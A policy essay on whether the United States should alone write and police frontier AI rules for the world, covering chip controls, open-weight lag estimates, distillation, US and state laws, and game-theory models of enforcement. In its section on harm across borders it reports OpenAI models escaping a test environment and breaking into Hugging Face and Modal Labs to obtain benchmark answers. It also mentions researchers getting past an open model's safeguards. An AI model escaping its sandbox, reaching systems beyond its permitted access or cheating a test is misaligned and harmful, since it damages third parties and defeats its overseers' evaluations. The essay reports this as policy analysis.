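# Should the United States set and enforce frontier AI rules for the world?

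## What leading and policing would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them at very high cost, and the leading companies are American. One proposal for making these models safe is for the United States alone to write the rules and make other countries follow them. The current US government rejects global AI governance, so the role is hypothetical for now.

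The proposal combines two activities that can be done separately. Leading means writing rules that others adopt by choice or because their firms want to sell in the leader's market. Policing means detecting breaches in other countries and penalizing them, and the state that does this is the enforcer. Leading takes fairly few resources, but policing requires a way to find out what foreign companies are doing, a way to punish breaches, and a rule clear enough for a foreign company to know when it has broken it.

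### Chips, weights and copies

According to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, had the highest score of any publicly available model on 3 December 2026. Anthropic's main American rivals are OpenAI and Google. The strongest Chinese developers, which include Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek, sometimes come close. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Newer American models have since pulled ahead.

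Whether a government can control such models depends partly on compute, the processing power that developers need to train and run them. Most compute comes from specialised chips in data centres. These chips are a chokepoint because few companies can make them and a government can license or block their sale.

Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has the weights can run it. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access through a service, so it can filter requests, refuse customers or withdraw the model. The maker of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights and cannot recall the copies. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, says this creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder. AISI also lists a benefit, which is that no provider can change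 or shut down a model that users host themselves. This is a large part of the appeal for foreign governments that worry about depending on Washington.

Anyone who has a model's weights still needs the hardware to run it. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the files of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended set-up uses 64 or more AI chips. Controlling chips therefore gives some control over open-weight models, but it is weak because a single well-equipped host can serve many users.

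Distillation also weakens control, because a developer can gain part of a stronger model's ability by training its own model on the stronger one's answers, without stealing the weights. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi judged that Moonshot had partly distilled its model from Claude, but that this was far from the whole explanation of its strength. If this one observer is right, selling access to a closed model already lets other developers copy some of its ability.

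### How far behind open-weight models are

A rule that binds only closed models works only until an open-weight model can do the same things. Several groups have tried to measure how long open-weight models take to catch up, and their estimates range from about two to ten months.

Raschka measured how far each open-weight model trailed closed models by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a general index of ability. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, the research group Epoch AI compared models on cybersecurity alone and found a wider gap (Lee and Barry, 2026).

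Subject matter probably explains much of the difference, because Epoch's own general index gives a figure close to Raschka's. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average lag since January at four months. Timing also matters. When Lee and Barry published on 16 October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on their cyber index. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, when that model was 64 days behind. The lag then grew by a day every day, as it does until a better open-weight model appears.

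The estimated lag of open models also depends on the choice of test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The low end came from 70 short, narrow tasks. An undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. All these studies compare publicly available models. Laboratories may have had stronger models in-house earlier, in which case the true lag is longer.

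Even the longer estimates leave a rule-maker little time. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could build working cyberattacks on its own. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported strong abilities of the same kind in Z.ai's open-weight model. The researchers used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested GLM-5.3 and rated its cyber abilities highly.

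### Four degrees of influence

The mildest way for the United States to shape other countries' rules is to set an example by making a rule for its own developers that lawmakers elsewhere copy because they think it sensible. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 used the amount of computation in training to identify the most powerful models. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that American state bills still take their thresholds from it. Countries can copy each other's rules in the same way, but they don't have to, and they can change the numbers. The European Union, for example, set a lower threshold than the order did.

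A government can also make compliance with its rules a condition of entering its market. New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI, works this way. It covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in New York, wherever the company has its headquarters, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains. How much pressure such a rule puts on a company depends on how much the company wants to do business there.

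Denying supplies affects even companies that do not want American customers. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, as Lau, Frame and colleagues reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The rule limits a Chinese laboratory's access to chips even if it has no American customers.

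The strongest degree is to compel others through sanctions or force. The government threatens or inflicts harm unrelated to the supply of AI. The clearest examples come from outside AI. The United States threatens to cut foreign banks off from dollars if they deal with certain Iranian entities, and in June 2025 it bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

Example and market conditions belong to leading. Denial and compulsion belong to policing, provided that they answer the breach of a rule.

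In all four cases Washington decides alone. A treaty body, by contrast, acts for its member states. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, for example, check nuclear material under agreements that each inspected state has accepted. In a club with shared votes, the members write the rules together. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, comes close to this model. Its members agree on a common list by consensus, and each then licenses its own exports.

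The "Brussels effect", a term from the legal scholar Anu Bradford, is the spread of European Union rules abroad without any foreign government's agreement. The EU regulates its own market, and companies then apply its rules everywhere because one product for the whole world costs less than two. The effect is weaker when a company can easily split its product by region. In frontier AI, training a second model for a second market would be very expensive, so companies tend to apply a rule about training worldwide. But they can easily switch off a filter on a model's answers for customers in another country.

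### Two hard cases

If the United States required a safety test only for models sold in the country, the rule would legally cover one market, but its effect abroad would depend on what developers had to do when a model failed. Users in Brazil would probably get the safer version too if the developer had to retrain the model, but not if it could pass by adding a filter for American users. Rules that apply to developers rather than products reach further. For example, New York will require large developers to submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and much of that use may take place outside the state.

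The sales test fails for open-weight models. A Chinese company could publish its weights, skip the American market and lose only American revenue, while users everywhere else ran the untested model. The test would therefore count as leading, quite possibly effective leading, but a rule for the world would need something more to reach developers that don't care about selling in the United States.

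The other hard case is a ban on chip exports meant to keep a lead. Defenders can fairly say that it serves safety, since it slows developers whose precautions the United States cannot check and gives the leader time to be careful. But the ban enforces a safety rule only if the target could get it lifted by changing its conduct, for example by letting inspectors in or testing its models as the United States does. Current American policy looks more like an effort to stay ahead whatever China does. The updated AI OVERWATCH Act, one of several chip bills before Congress, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. The policy has also loosened for commercial reasons. In December 2025 the administration agreed to sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, after what Lau and colleagues describe as months of lobbying by the company's chief executive. They mention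 no condition in the bill or the licences on how Chinese developers test their models. Washington could use the same controls to enforce a safety rule if it made access to chips depend on following one.

### What the United States requires at home

The main federal measure is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of cyber ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of such models may give the government access to them for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance. According to an analysis in Just Security, the president could hardly have gone further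 alone, because a compulsory scheme would need an existing or new statute.

The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the voluntary design leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether developers are taking part. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House finished the detailed framework by early August and kept it confidential, and that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or disclose that a review took place. The framework also does not apply to open models after their release. A source told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the framework relies on companies wanting the government's goodwill, which China does not care about.

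American companies do care, and for them the arrangement has been less voluntary than its text suggests. According to CSIS, the government used an export control directive on 12 June to block non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Two weeks later, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of vetted organisations. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, critics at the Center for American Progress call the framework voluntary in name only.

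Six companies made further voluntary commitments on 29 September by signing a one-page White House accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that they promised internal controls, an internal safety team, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the year and adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

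The binding rules written specifically for frontier developers are state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Its heavier duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027 and adds compulsory independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. These laws mostly require companies to assess their risks, explain how they will manage them and report incidents. None includes the shutdown requirement from an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. All three let companies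 meet some duties by following equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), but Congress has not yet provided a comprehensive set.

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law as of 2 December, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). A leading candidate is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the bill would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses "an imminent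 catastrophic risk". One of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would stay in force. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but any bill will still have to avoid a veto from President Trump or win enough votes to override one.

This leaves Washington with little to enforce. It can hardly claim to be enforcing a common rule if it punishes a foreign company for skipping a review that American companies are free to skip. A foreign developer also cannot comply with a benchmark it is not allowed to read. The California and New York laws are binding, but states do not control chip exports or sanctions. The suspension power in the FRONTIER Act would be the closest thing to an enforceable federal standard, but the act is still a bill.

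## The argument for a single enforcer

Washington has little to enforce today, but Congress could change that. The case for a single enforcer is about who should act once a rule exists. It rests on six premises:

1. Frontier AI can do serious harm across borders.
2. Lax rules in one country undo strict rules elsewhere.
3. A shared institution would come too late.
4. One state has the means to enforce.
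5. That state would use them for safety.
6. Other countries would comply rather than leave.

The conclusion requires all six premises. A state that had the means to enforce rules but used them for commercial advantage, for example, would police others without making anyone safer. The last three premises depend on evidence, presented later, about American chips and models, the American record and other countries' alternatives. The first three describe the problem an enforcer is supposed to solve.

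### Hegemonic stability

The idea that cooperation between states needs one strong leader owes most to the economic historian Charles Kindleberger. In *The World in Depression* (1973), he argued that the slump of the 1930s was so long and deep because Britain could no longer steady the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. A steadying power, in his account, leaves its market open when other countries are desperate to sell, keeps lending abroad and supplies cash during a banking panic. Countries that contribute nothing benefit too, so each would rather leave the job to someone else, and only a very large economy gains enough to do it alone.

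Political scientists turned this into a general "hegemonic stability theory", in which a dominant state, the hegemon, makes cooperation possible. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, distinguished a benevolent version, in which the hegemon provides the benefit largely at its own expense, from a coercive one, in which it makes others contribute. Kindleberger's steadying power mostly gives things away, whereas an enforcer of AI rules would mostly impose burdens on others, so his history better supports the United States providing benefits to other countries than enforcing rules on them.

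Both versions assume that the benefit is a public good, which everyone enjoys whether or not they helped provide it. Protection from AI-driven cyberattacks roughly fits this definition. Both also assume that other states cannot organise themselves, and Snidal thought the theory was likely to fail on this point. His models show that a hegemon's decline can leave the world better off overall, with the gains more fairly shared, because a small group of states may then have reason to act together. The theory therefore favours a single enforcer only where no such group can form.

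### Harm across borders

In July 2026 OpenAI tested two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, on a benchmark of hacking skill. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the models used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of the test environment and reach a machine with internet access. They then worked out that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might hold the answers to the test, and broke in. The Indian Express's *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms* reports that the models targeted Hugging Face and another company, Modal Labs, over four days. The method did not require the victims to be in the same country as the developer.

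AI's cybersecurity capabilities are doubling every five months, according to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* by Fist, Khan and colleagues.

Some writers doubt that the dangers are so great. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argued that AI was unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats and was already strengthening America's cyber defences. They wrote in January 2025, a year and a half before the Hugging Face break-in. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, is just as sceptical about global regulation but thinks AI is lowering the expertise needed to make dangerous pathogens. The premise that AI poses grave dangers is secure for cyberattacks, plausible for biology, and still a forecast for AI systems that escape human control altogether.

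### The least careful country

Whether one lax country can undo everyone else's care depends on how individual efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three cases. Under the usual assumption, the result is the sum of all members' contributions. Under the weakest-link rule, it equals the smallest contribution, as with a sea wall that is only as good as its lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, it equals the largest, as when many laboratories look for a vaccine and only one needs to succeed.

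Protection against misuse seems to be only as strong as the least guarded capable model. A criminal who wants to attack a hospital's computers will pick the least guarded model that can do the job, wherever its maker is based. Before the US government restricted Mythos-class models, a co-founder of Z.ai had said that China would have an equivalent before the end of 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. In that case, the US restrictions provided only months of protection.

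The comparison is not exact, though. Only countries with a capable developer can weaken the chain by failing to regulate developers, so few countries matter in this respect. Effort elsewhere also helps, because a hospital that has fixed its software is safer whatever model the attacker uses. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, use the term "weaker-link" for goods like this, where the smallest contribution has the most effect but others also matter, and consider them common in international problems.

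Weakest-link theory also supports policing less than it first seems to. Hirshleifer found that people's contributions to a shared good fall short by much less under the weakest-link rule than in the usual case, where contributions add up. If everybody else has built a high wall, a landowner who builds a low one floods his own fields along with his neighbours'. He has good reason to match them, but he may lack the money, or the confidence that they will do their part.

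Smallpox is the classic example. According to *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007), theory suggests that eradication should not have suffered from free-riding, which means enjoying a benefit while leaving the cost to others. Some countries lacked the capacity to eliminate the disease and needed help. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* recounts that Brazil and many African countries at first declined to start vaccination programmes, and that dedicated funding from 1967 helped to change that. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed the campaign despite their rivalry, according to *Rethinking malaria*. Even then, raising the money was hard, although Barrett puts the benefits at more than 400 times the cost.

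A government gained almost nothing by leaving its people unvaccinated against smallpox, but one that lets its AI developers skip safety work may gain speed, revenue and military advantage, while foreigners bear part of the risk. This difference helps the case for an enforcer, because aid and reassurance will not be enough where the temptation is strong. But if a country only lacks the skill to test models, sharing the tests would do more good than threatening sanctions.

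### Would a shared institution come too late?

The usual cautionary example is the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions that lapsed at the end of 2012 after having little effect. *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, in Issues in Science and Technology, attributes this to free-riding. Koonin expects AI agreements to fare worse, because a country that breaks one gains military as well as economic advantages.

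*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) shows how large the shortfall can be. In its simplest model, each country sets its carbon price by counting only the damage it suffers itself. If γ is the worldwide damage from one more tonne of emissions and θ is the country's share of the world economy, the country sets a price of θ × γ, while the best price for the world is γ. Ten equal countries would each set a tenth of the best price. With countries of their actual sizes, the average is about 12% of the best price. A large country does more than a small one, so hegemonic stability theory is partly right, but the large country still does far too little.

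Voluntary alliances barely improve on countries acting alone. Two countries that join forces count each other's damage and so double their price. As more countries join, the agreed price rises further above what each would choose alone, so each has more to gain by leaving. When the countries in the model are identical, the only stable coalitions have two or three members.

Nordhaus's solution is a club whose members keep a minimum carbon price and put a tariff on all imports from countries that do not. He calls the tariff an external penalty because it works through trade, which is unrelated to the original problem, and so it changes what each country stands to gain. In his calculations, a fairly low tariff brings in most countries if the target carbon price is no more than $50 a tonne. A successful club needs a benefit that members can share, terms that suit each member, a cheap way to exclude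 or penalise outsiders, and a membership that nobody wants to leave.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, took a similar approach and succeeded partly because its members threatened to restrict trade with countries that stayed out, according to *Earth stewardship*. But it was an easy case. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists strong scientific agreement, reasonable substitutes for the banned chemicals, and benefits that exceeded the costs for most countries. Frontier AI has no such substitute, and experts disagree about the danger.

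Speed is the best argument against waiting for a treaty. If cyber capabilities double every five months, they will double almost five times during two years of negotiation. Washington can act faster, as its June directive on two Anthropic models showed. But a single enforcer needs a clear rule and a way to detect violations as much as a treaty body does. Fist and colleagues still list verification technology among the things governments need to develop.

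The premise therefore holds against a new universal body, such as those proposed at the United Nations, but is much weaker against a club. A few countries that supply chips and equipment could agree on penalties without waiting for everyone else, and Nordhaus's analysis does not depend on a single country imposing them. An agreement between the United States and China would need even fewer signatories.

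### A worked example

A small example with invented numbers shows what a penalty can do and what happens if the enforcer exempts itself. Two states, an enforcer and a policed state, each choose whether to comply with a safety rule or cut corners. The table gives the enforcer's payoff first.

| | Policed state complies | Policed state cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Enforcer complies** | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
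| **Enforcer cuts corners** | 12, 4 | 6, 6 |

Without penalties, each state does better by 2 if it cuts corners, whatever the other state does. It gets 12 instead of 10 if the other state complies, and 6 instead of 4 if the other state cuts corners. Both states therefore cut corners and end with 6 each, although both could have had 10 by complying. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett (1999) writes that when such a game has only one round, the lack of a central authority is "fatal to the collective good".

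Now let the enforcer detect a breach with probability p and impose a fine F. The expected penalty is p × F, and the policed state subtracts it whenever it cuts corners:

- If the enforcer complies, the policed state gets 10 by complying and 12 − pF by cutting corners.
- If the enforcer cuts corners, the policed state gets 4 by complying and 6 − pF by cutting corners.

In both situations, a state does better by complying when pF, the chance of detection multiplied by the fine, is greater than 2. The less likely detection is, the larger the fine must be. With a one-in-two chance of detection, the fine must exceed 4. With a one-in-ten chance, it must exceed 20, which is twice what a state earns when everyone complies.

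Mistaken punishment makes deterrence harder still. If the enforcer also punishes a compliant state with probability q, complying brings 10 − qF against a compliant enforcer, and the condition becomes (p − q) × F > 2. No fine is large enough to meet this condition if the enforcer punishes compliant states as often as violators.

If something such as the enforcer's own courts or a group of allies imposes the same expected penalty on the enforcer, both states comply and each gets 10. Supporters of a single enforcer have this outcome in mind.

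Suppose instead that the penalty applies only to the policed state, which then complies whatever the enforcer does. Knowing this, the enforcer cuts corners, because that brings it 12 and complying would bring it 10. The policed state gets 4. It had 6 with no regime, so enforcement has made it worse off by 2. Cheating would not help, because it would bring 6 − pF, which is less than 4. The policed state could do better by reducing pF, either by hiding its work better or by depending less on whatever the enforcer can withhold.

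The two states together still get 16, compared with 12 under no regime. The enforcer gains 6 and the policed state loses 2, so an exempt enforcer could in principle buy the other state's consent with a payment of between 2 and 6, leaving both better off than under no regime. The problem also disappears if the enforcer wouldn't benefit overall from cutting corners, for instance because it expects to lose more from accidents at home than the 2 it gains.

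States can also cooperate without an enforcer if they play many rounds. Suppose each complies until the other cheats and then cuts corners forever. A state that cheats gains 2 once and loses 4 in every later round. If it values each round at a fraction d of the one before, the later losses are worth 4d / (1 − d), which exceeds 2 when d is greater than one third. Nordhaus notes that repetition can support better outcomes but that free-riding gets in the way when there are many countries; here there are only two leading AI powers. The threat of retaliation works only if each side can see the other's breaches, and it fails if either believes that one round's lead could decide the contest permanently.

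### Slowing alone

The debate over slowing AI development took off on 28 July 2026 with an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Employees of the leading AI companies signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They warn that AI companies may soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone can understand or control them. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing that research. The aim is to be able to slow down if necessary, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The signatories disagreed about much else. The Decoder reports that one Google employee thought pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because having a plan would be better than panicking.

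The letter assumes that nobody wants to slow down alone, since every company and country is under competitive pressure. The essay *America First* soon questioned this. American companies often complain that Chinese developers copy their models. If they are right, it argues, slowing American models might slow everyone, even without a treaty. The essay calls this speculation and suggests measuring how much of each foreign model derives from American ones.

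ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes the fullest case for a single enforcer. It builds on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. Based on past experience, that advantage should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation reduces the lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves a gap close to the one researchers observe. ChinaTalk thinks copying in a broader sense reduces the lead slightly more, because followers also buy older training data at a discount and learn which techniques work.

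By a rough calculation from these figures, American laboratories could slow down alone to a limited extent and stay ahead. Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, so if each doubling counts equally, each adds a little over three months to the lead. If the laboratories gave up half their compute, they would lose about three months and still be ahead. If they gave up three quarters, they would lose 6.5 months, the whole of the present gap, unless Chinese developers also gained less from copying as the gap closed.

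ChinaTalk also considers a rule that makes companies wait longer before releasing finished models. If copying American models saves Chinese developers six months, and American companies delay each release by six months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from. The balance between the two countries might then hardly change.

The Hindustan Times article *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares China to a water-skier, who can sometimes move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. It reports Anthropic's finding that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. It also reports that the founder of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, told staff in July to stop using distillation and admitted that this was making the company fall behind.

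There is good evidence on the other side. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), whose author works at the AI company Zyphra, argues that copied answers mainly help a model get started, and that the big gains come later from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its own successes. DeepSeek showed early on that a model could learn to reason this way without any copied examples, though less efficiently. Chinese companies could also pay Chinese experts to write training data. On this account, losing access to American models would raise Chinese developers' expenses and slow them somewhat, but would not stop them.

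Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* takes a middle position. It says that distillation can help labs catch up much faster, but that the campaigns Anthropic disclosed had very mixed effects. Some copying needs no access to a model at all, because knowing that something can be done is a large part of what helps. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with little public information.

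The published lags cannot settle the dispute because, as *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains, they measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The effect of slowing alone depends on how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present position, which can only be forecast. A follower six months behind might need two years to get there without new advances from the leader to draw on, or only seven months if it had never relied on them much.

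### The enforcer's dilemma

The argument for a single enforcer has a problem however much followers depend on American models. If they depend on them heavily, the United States can slow them by slowing its own AI development and may not need to police anyone. Withholding the models will not make followers comply if they depend on them only a little.

The dilemma is real for models but weaker for chips, because a developer that can do without American models may still need American chips to train its own. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relays reports that Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, delayed releases after losing access to rented chips. It also reports that DeepSeek is moving to Chinese-made chips from Huawei, so dependence on American chips may not last either.

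Slowing China's AI development also only postpones the day it gains a dangerous capability. It does not make Chinese developers test their models or add safeguards once they get there. Anthropic said it was fighting distillation because Chinese companies were releasing models close to the frontier without guardrails, according to the Hindustan Times. Delay may be enough if it gives defenders time to fix their software, but somebody still has to influence developers' conduct if the danger lies in how they train and release a model.

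The two strategies can work against each other. Anthropic says distillers harvest 90% to 99% less data because of its new defences. If the defences last, Chinese developers will fall further behind for a while, but their progress will depend less on the American pace, so a later American slowdown would slow them less. A government that wanted to preserve that dependence would have to tolerate some copying, which neither the companies nor Washington seems willing to do.

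Even if slowing alone is feasible, a US government may never feel far enough ahead to try it. Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large the lead would have to be. Nobody had a clear answer, and Qian concludes that the implicit answer is that larger is always better.

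### Sceptics of any control

Koonin rejects both strategies. He argues that "no jurisdiction can unilaterally constrain what capabilities exist", because researchers publish their methods, anyone can rent compute and people can copy model weights in seconds. Inspectors can find the large plants and rare materials that nuclear weapons need, he says, but a data centre training a dangerous model looks from outside much like one forecasting the weather. He adds that banks submit to supervision because they need a charter and access to the central bank, while an AI company could move abroad or publish its weights. He thinks rules that slow only Western developers would put less accountable ones in the lead. McBride and Thierer likewise expect other countries to use any American restraint to catch up or overtake.

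Koonin is right that outsiders can't easily tell what a data centre is doing, but he overstates how easy it is to reach the frontier. People can build small models in a bedroom, but frontier models need huge numbers of scarce chips. If compute were as freely available as he suggests, a rule on rented chips could hardly have delayed Zhipu. He could reply that such controls only postpone a capability, and ChinaTalk's figures, all in months, support this. His objection is strongest for open-weight models, because no fine or export ban can recall published weights. An enforcer would have to find out about a dangerous model and act before its release.

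## Why the role might attract the United States, and why its government declines it

The United States would have to spend money, gather intelligence and give up goodwill to find a dangerous foreign model before its release and stop it. Washington would take this on only if it expected benefits it could not get more easily in another way.

### Possible gains

The most obvious benefit is protection from dangerous models built abroad. If enforcement delayed an open-weight model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3, American hospitals and power companies would have more time to fix their software. But other countries would get the same protection without contributing to the enforcement.

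A stronger reason is that Washington could regulate its own companies without helping their rivals. If the same rule bound Chinese developers, the objection that they would use any American delay to catch up would be much weaker. In the worked example above, both states would move from 6 points to 10. The gain depends on enforcing the rule on Chinese developers in particular, because French or Brazilian developers are not close to overtaking American ones.

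American companies might also like to follow one set of rules everywhere, but a US enforcer could hardly guarantee that. Other countries would have to give up their own AI laws, and Congress has not even replaced those of the American states. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* expects the new Congress to be far less likely to do so, because Democratic proposals generally treat federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed. Foreign parliaments would probably also treat American rules as a minimum.

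If Washington wrote the rules, it could base them on tests and security practices that American developers already use, which would make compliance cheaper for them. But it could gain this advantage without policing the rules, because customers who buy American systems tend to get American standards with them. The Institute for Progress (IFP) lists American and allied-led standards among the aims of a government programme that promotes AI exports.

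Control over access to chips or models would also give Washington leverage in trade and security deals. It could withhold chips over a tariff dispute as well as a failed safety test, but each time it did so over tariffs, other countries would have less reason to believe that the rule was about safety. Washington could also agree to weaker enforcement in exchange for concessions. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft*, critics accuse Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of failing to close loopholes in the chip controls, and the Wall Street Journal reported that he had been reluctant to anger Beijing during trade talks.

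Finally, the United States would not have to share control if it enforced the rules alone. In September 2026, more than 20 leaders endorsed a call by Norway and Finland for compulsory independent testing of frontier models and international reporting of incidents, The Irish Times reported. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. If the United States acted alone, it would not have to answer to such a body, but its present policy of refusing to join one already achieves that.

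### The costs

The United States would have to bind its own companies first, which would mean giving up the voluntary approach of the June executive order.

Inspection would strain a government that is already short of negotiators. IFP notes that Washington spent a year in intensive high-level talks on its AI agreements with the United Arab Emirates and could not repeat that effort in dozens of countries. The Emirates wanted the deal, so a country that didn't want inspectors in its data centres would take more work, and intelligence agencies would have to fill the gaps. Testing also needs skilled staff, and in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask whether staffing changes have weakened the federal centre that evaluates models.

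Lost sales are harder to predict. American companies accounted for more than half of the investment in AI data centres outside the United States as of 2025, according to IFP, so they could lose a lot of business if customers see them as tools for enforcing American rules. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* says that fear of an American "kill switch" is pushing European and other partners towards digital sovereignty, meaning more control over their own AI systems. Some governments might favour local suppliers in public contracts, though in early 2026 the council judged this more a risk than a reality.

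Other countries could also retaliate. During the trade war of 2025, tariffs between the United States and China passed 100%. WVIA's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026) reports that, as part of the truce, China suspended export controls on rare earths, which high-tech manufacturers need. China could impose those controls again.

An enforcer is also blamed for what it misses. UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell has demanded that Lutnick explain why his department did not act on a classified warning in May about Megaspeed, a company suspected of smuggling American technology to China. If the US government promised to keep dangerous models off the market and one it missed was used in a major cyberattack, officials would likewise be asked why they had not stopped it.

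### Country, administration and companies

The benefits and burdens of this role fall on different people. The country as a whole has an interest in avoiding disasters for as long as frontier AI exists. President Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his administration has tied its reputation to the AI industry's growth. In *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?*, Smith (2025) quotes an official who said the president became more interested in AI when he saw how much money AI companies could raise and spend. Many in the administration believed that AI was behind almost all of the country's economic growth. The burdens of enforcing rules would arrive during this presidency, while much of the benefit would be accidents that didn't happen.

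The companies want different things. At the UN Security Council in September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic said that no single actor should dominate AI and urged international cooperation on its risks, according to News' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026). Their position supports shared rules but is hard to reconcile with an American monopoly on enforcement. Still, model developers would benefit if somebody held their foreign competitors to the same standard. Nvidia has less to gain because it sells chips, and it would lose revenue over other companies' conduct if the penalty for an unsafe model were a ban on chip sales. Its former chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned in November, had supported looser export rules.

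### The refusal

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. He also announced that US documents would now call the technology "super intelligence", or SI. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, as Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech* reported. He compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, which he also dismissed.

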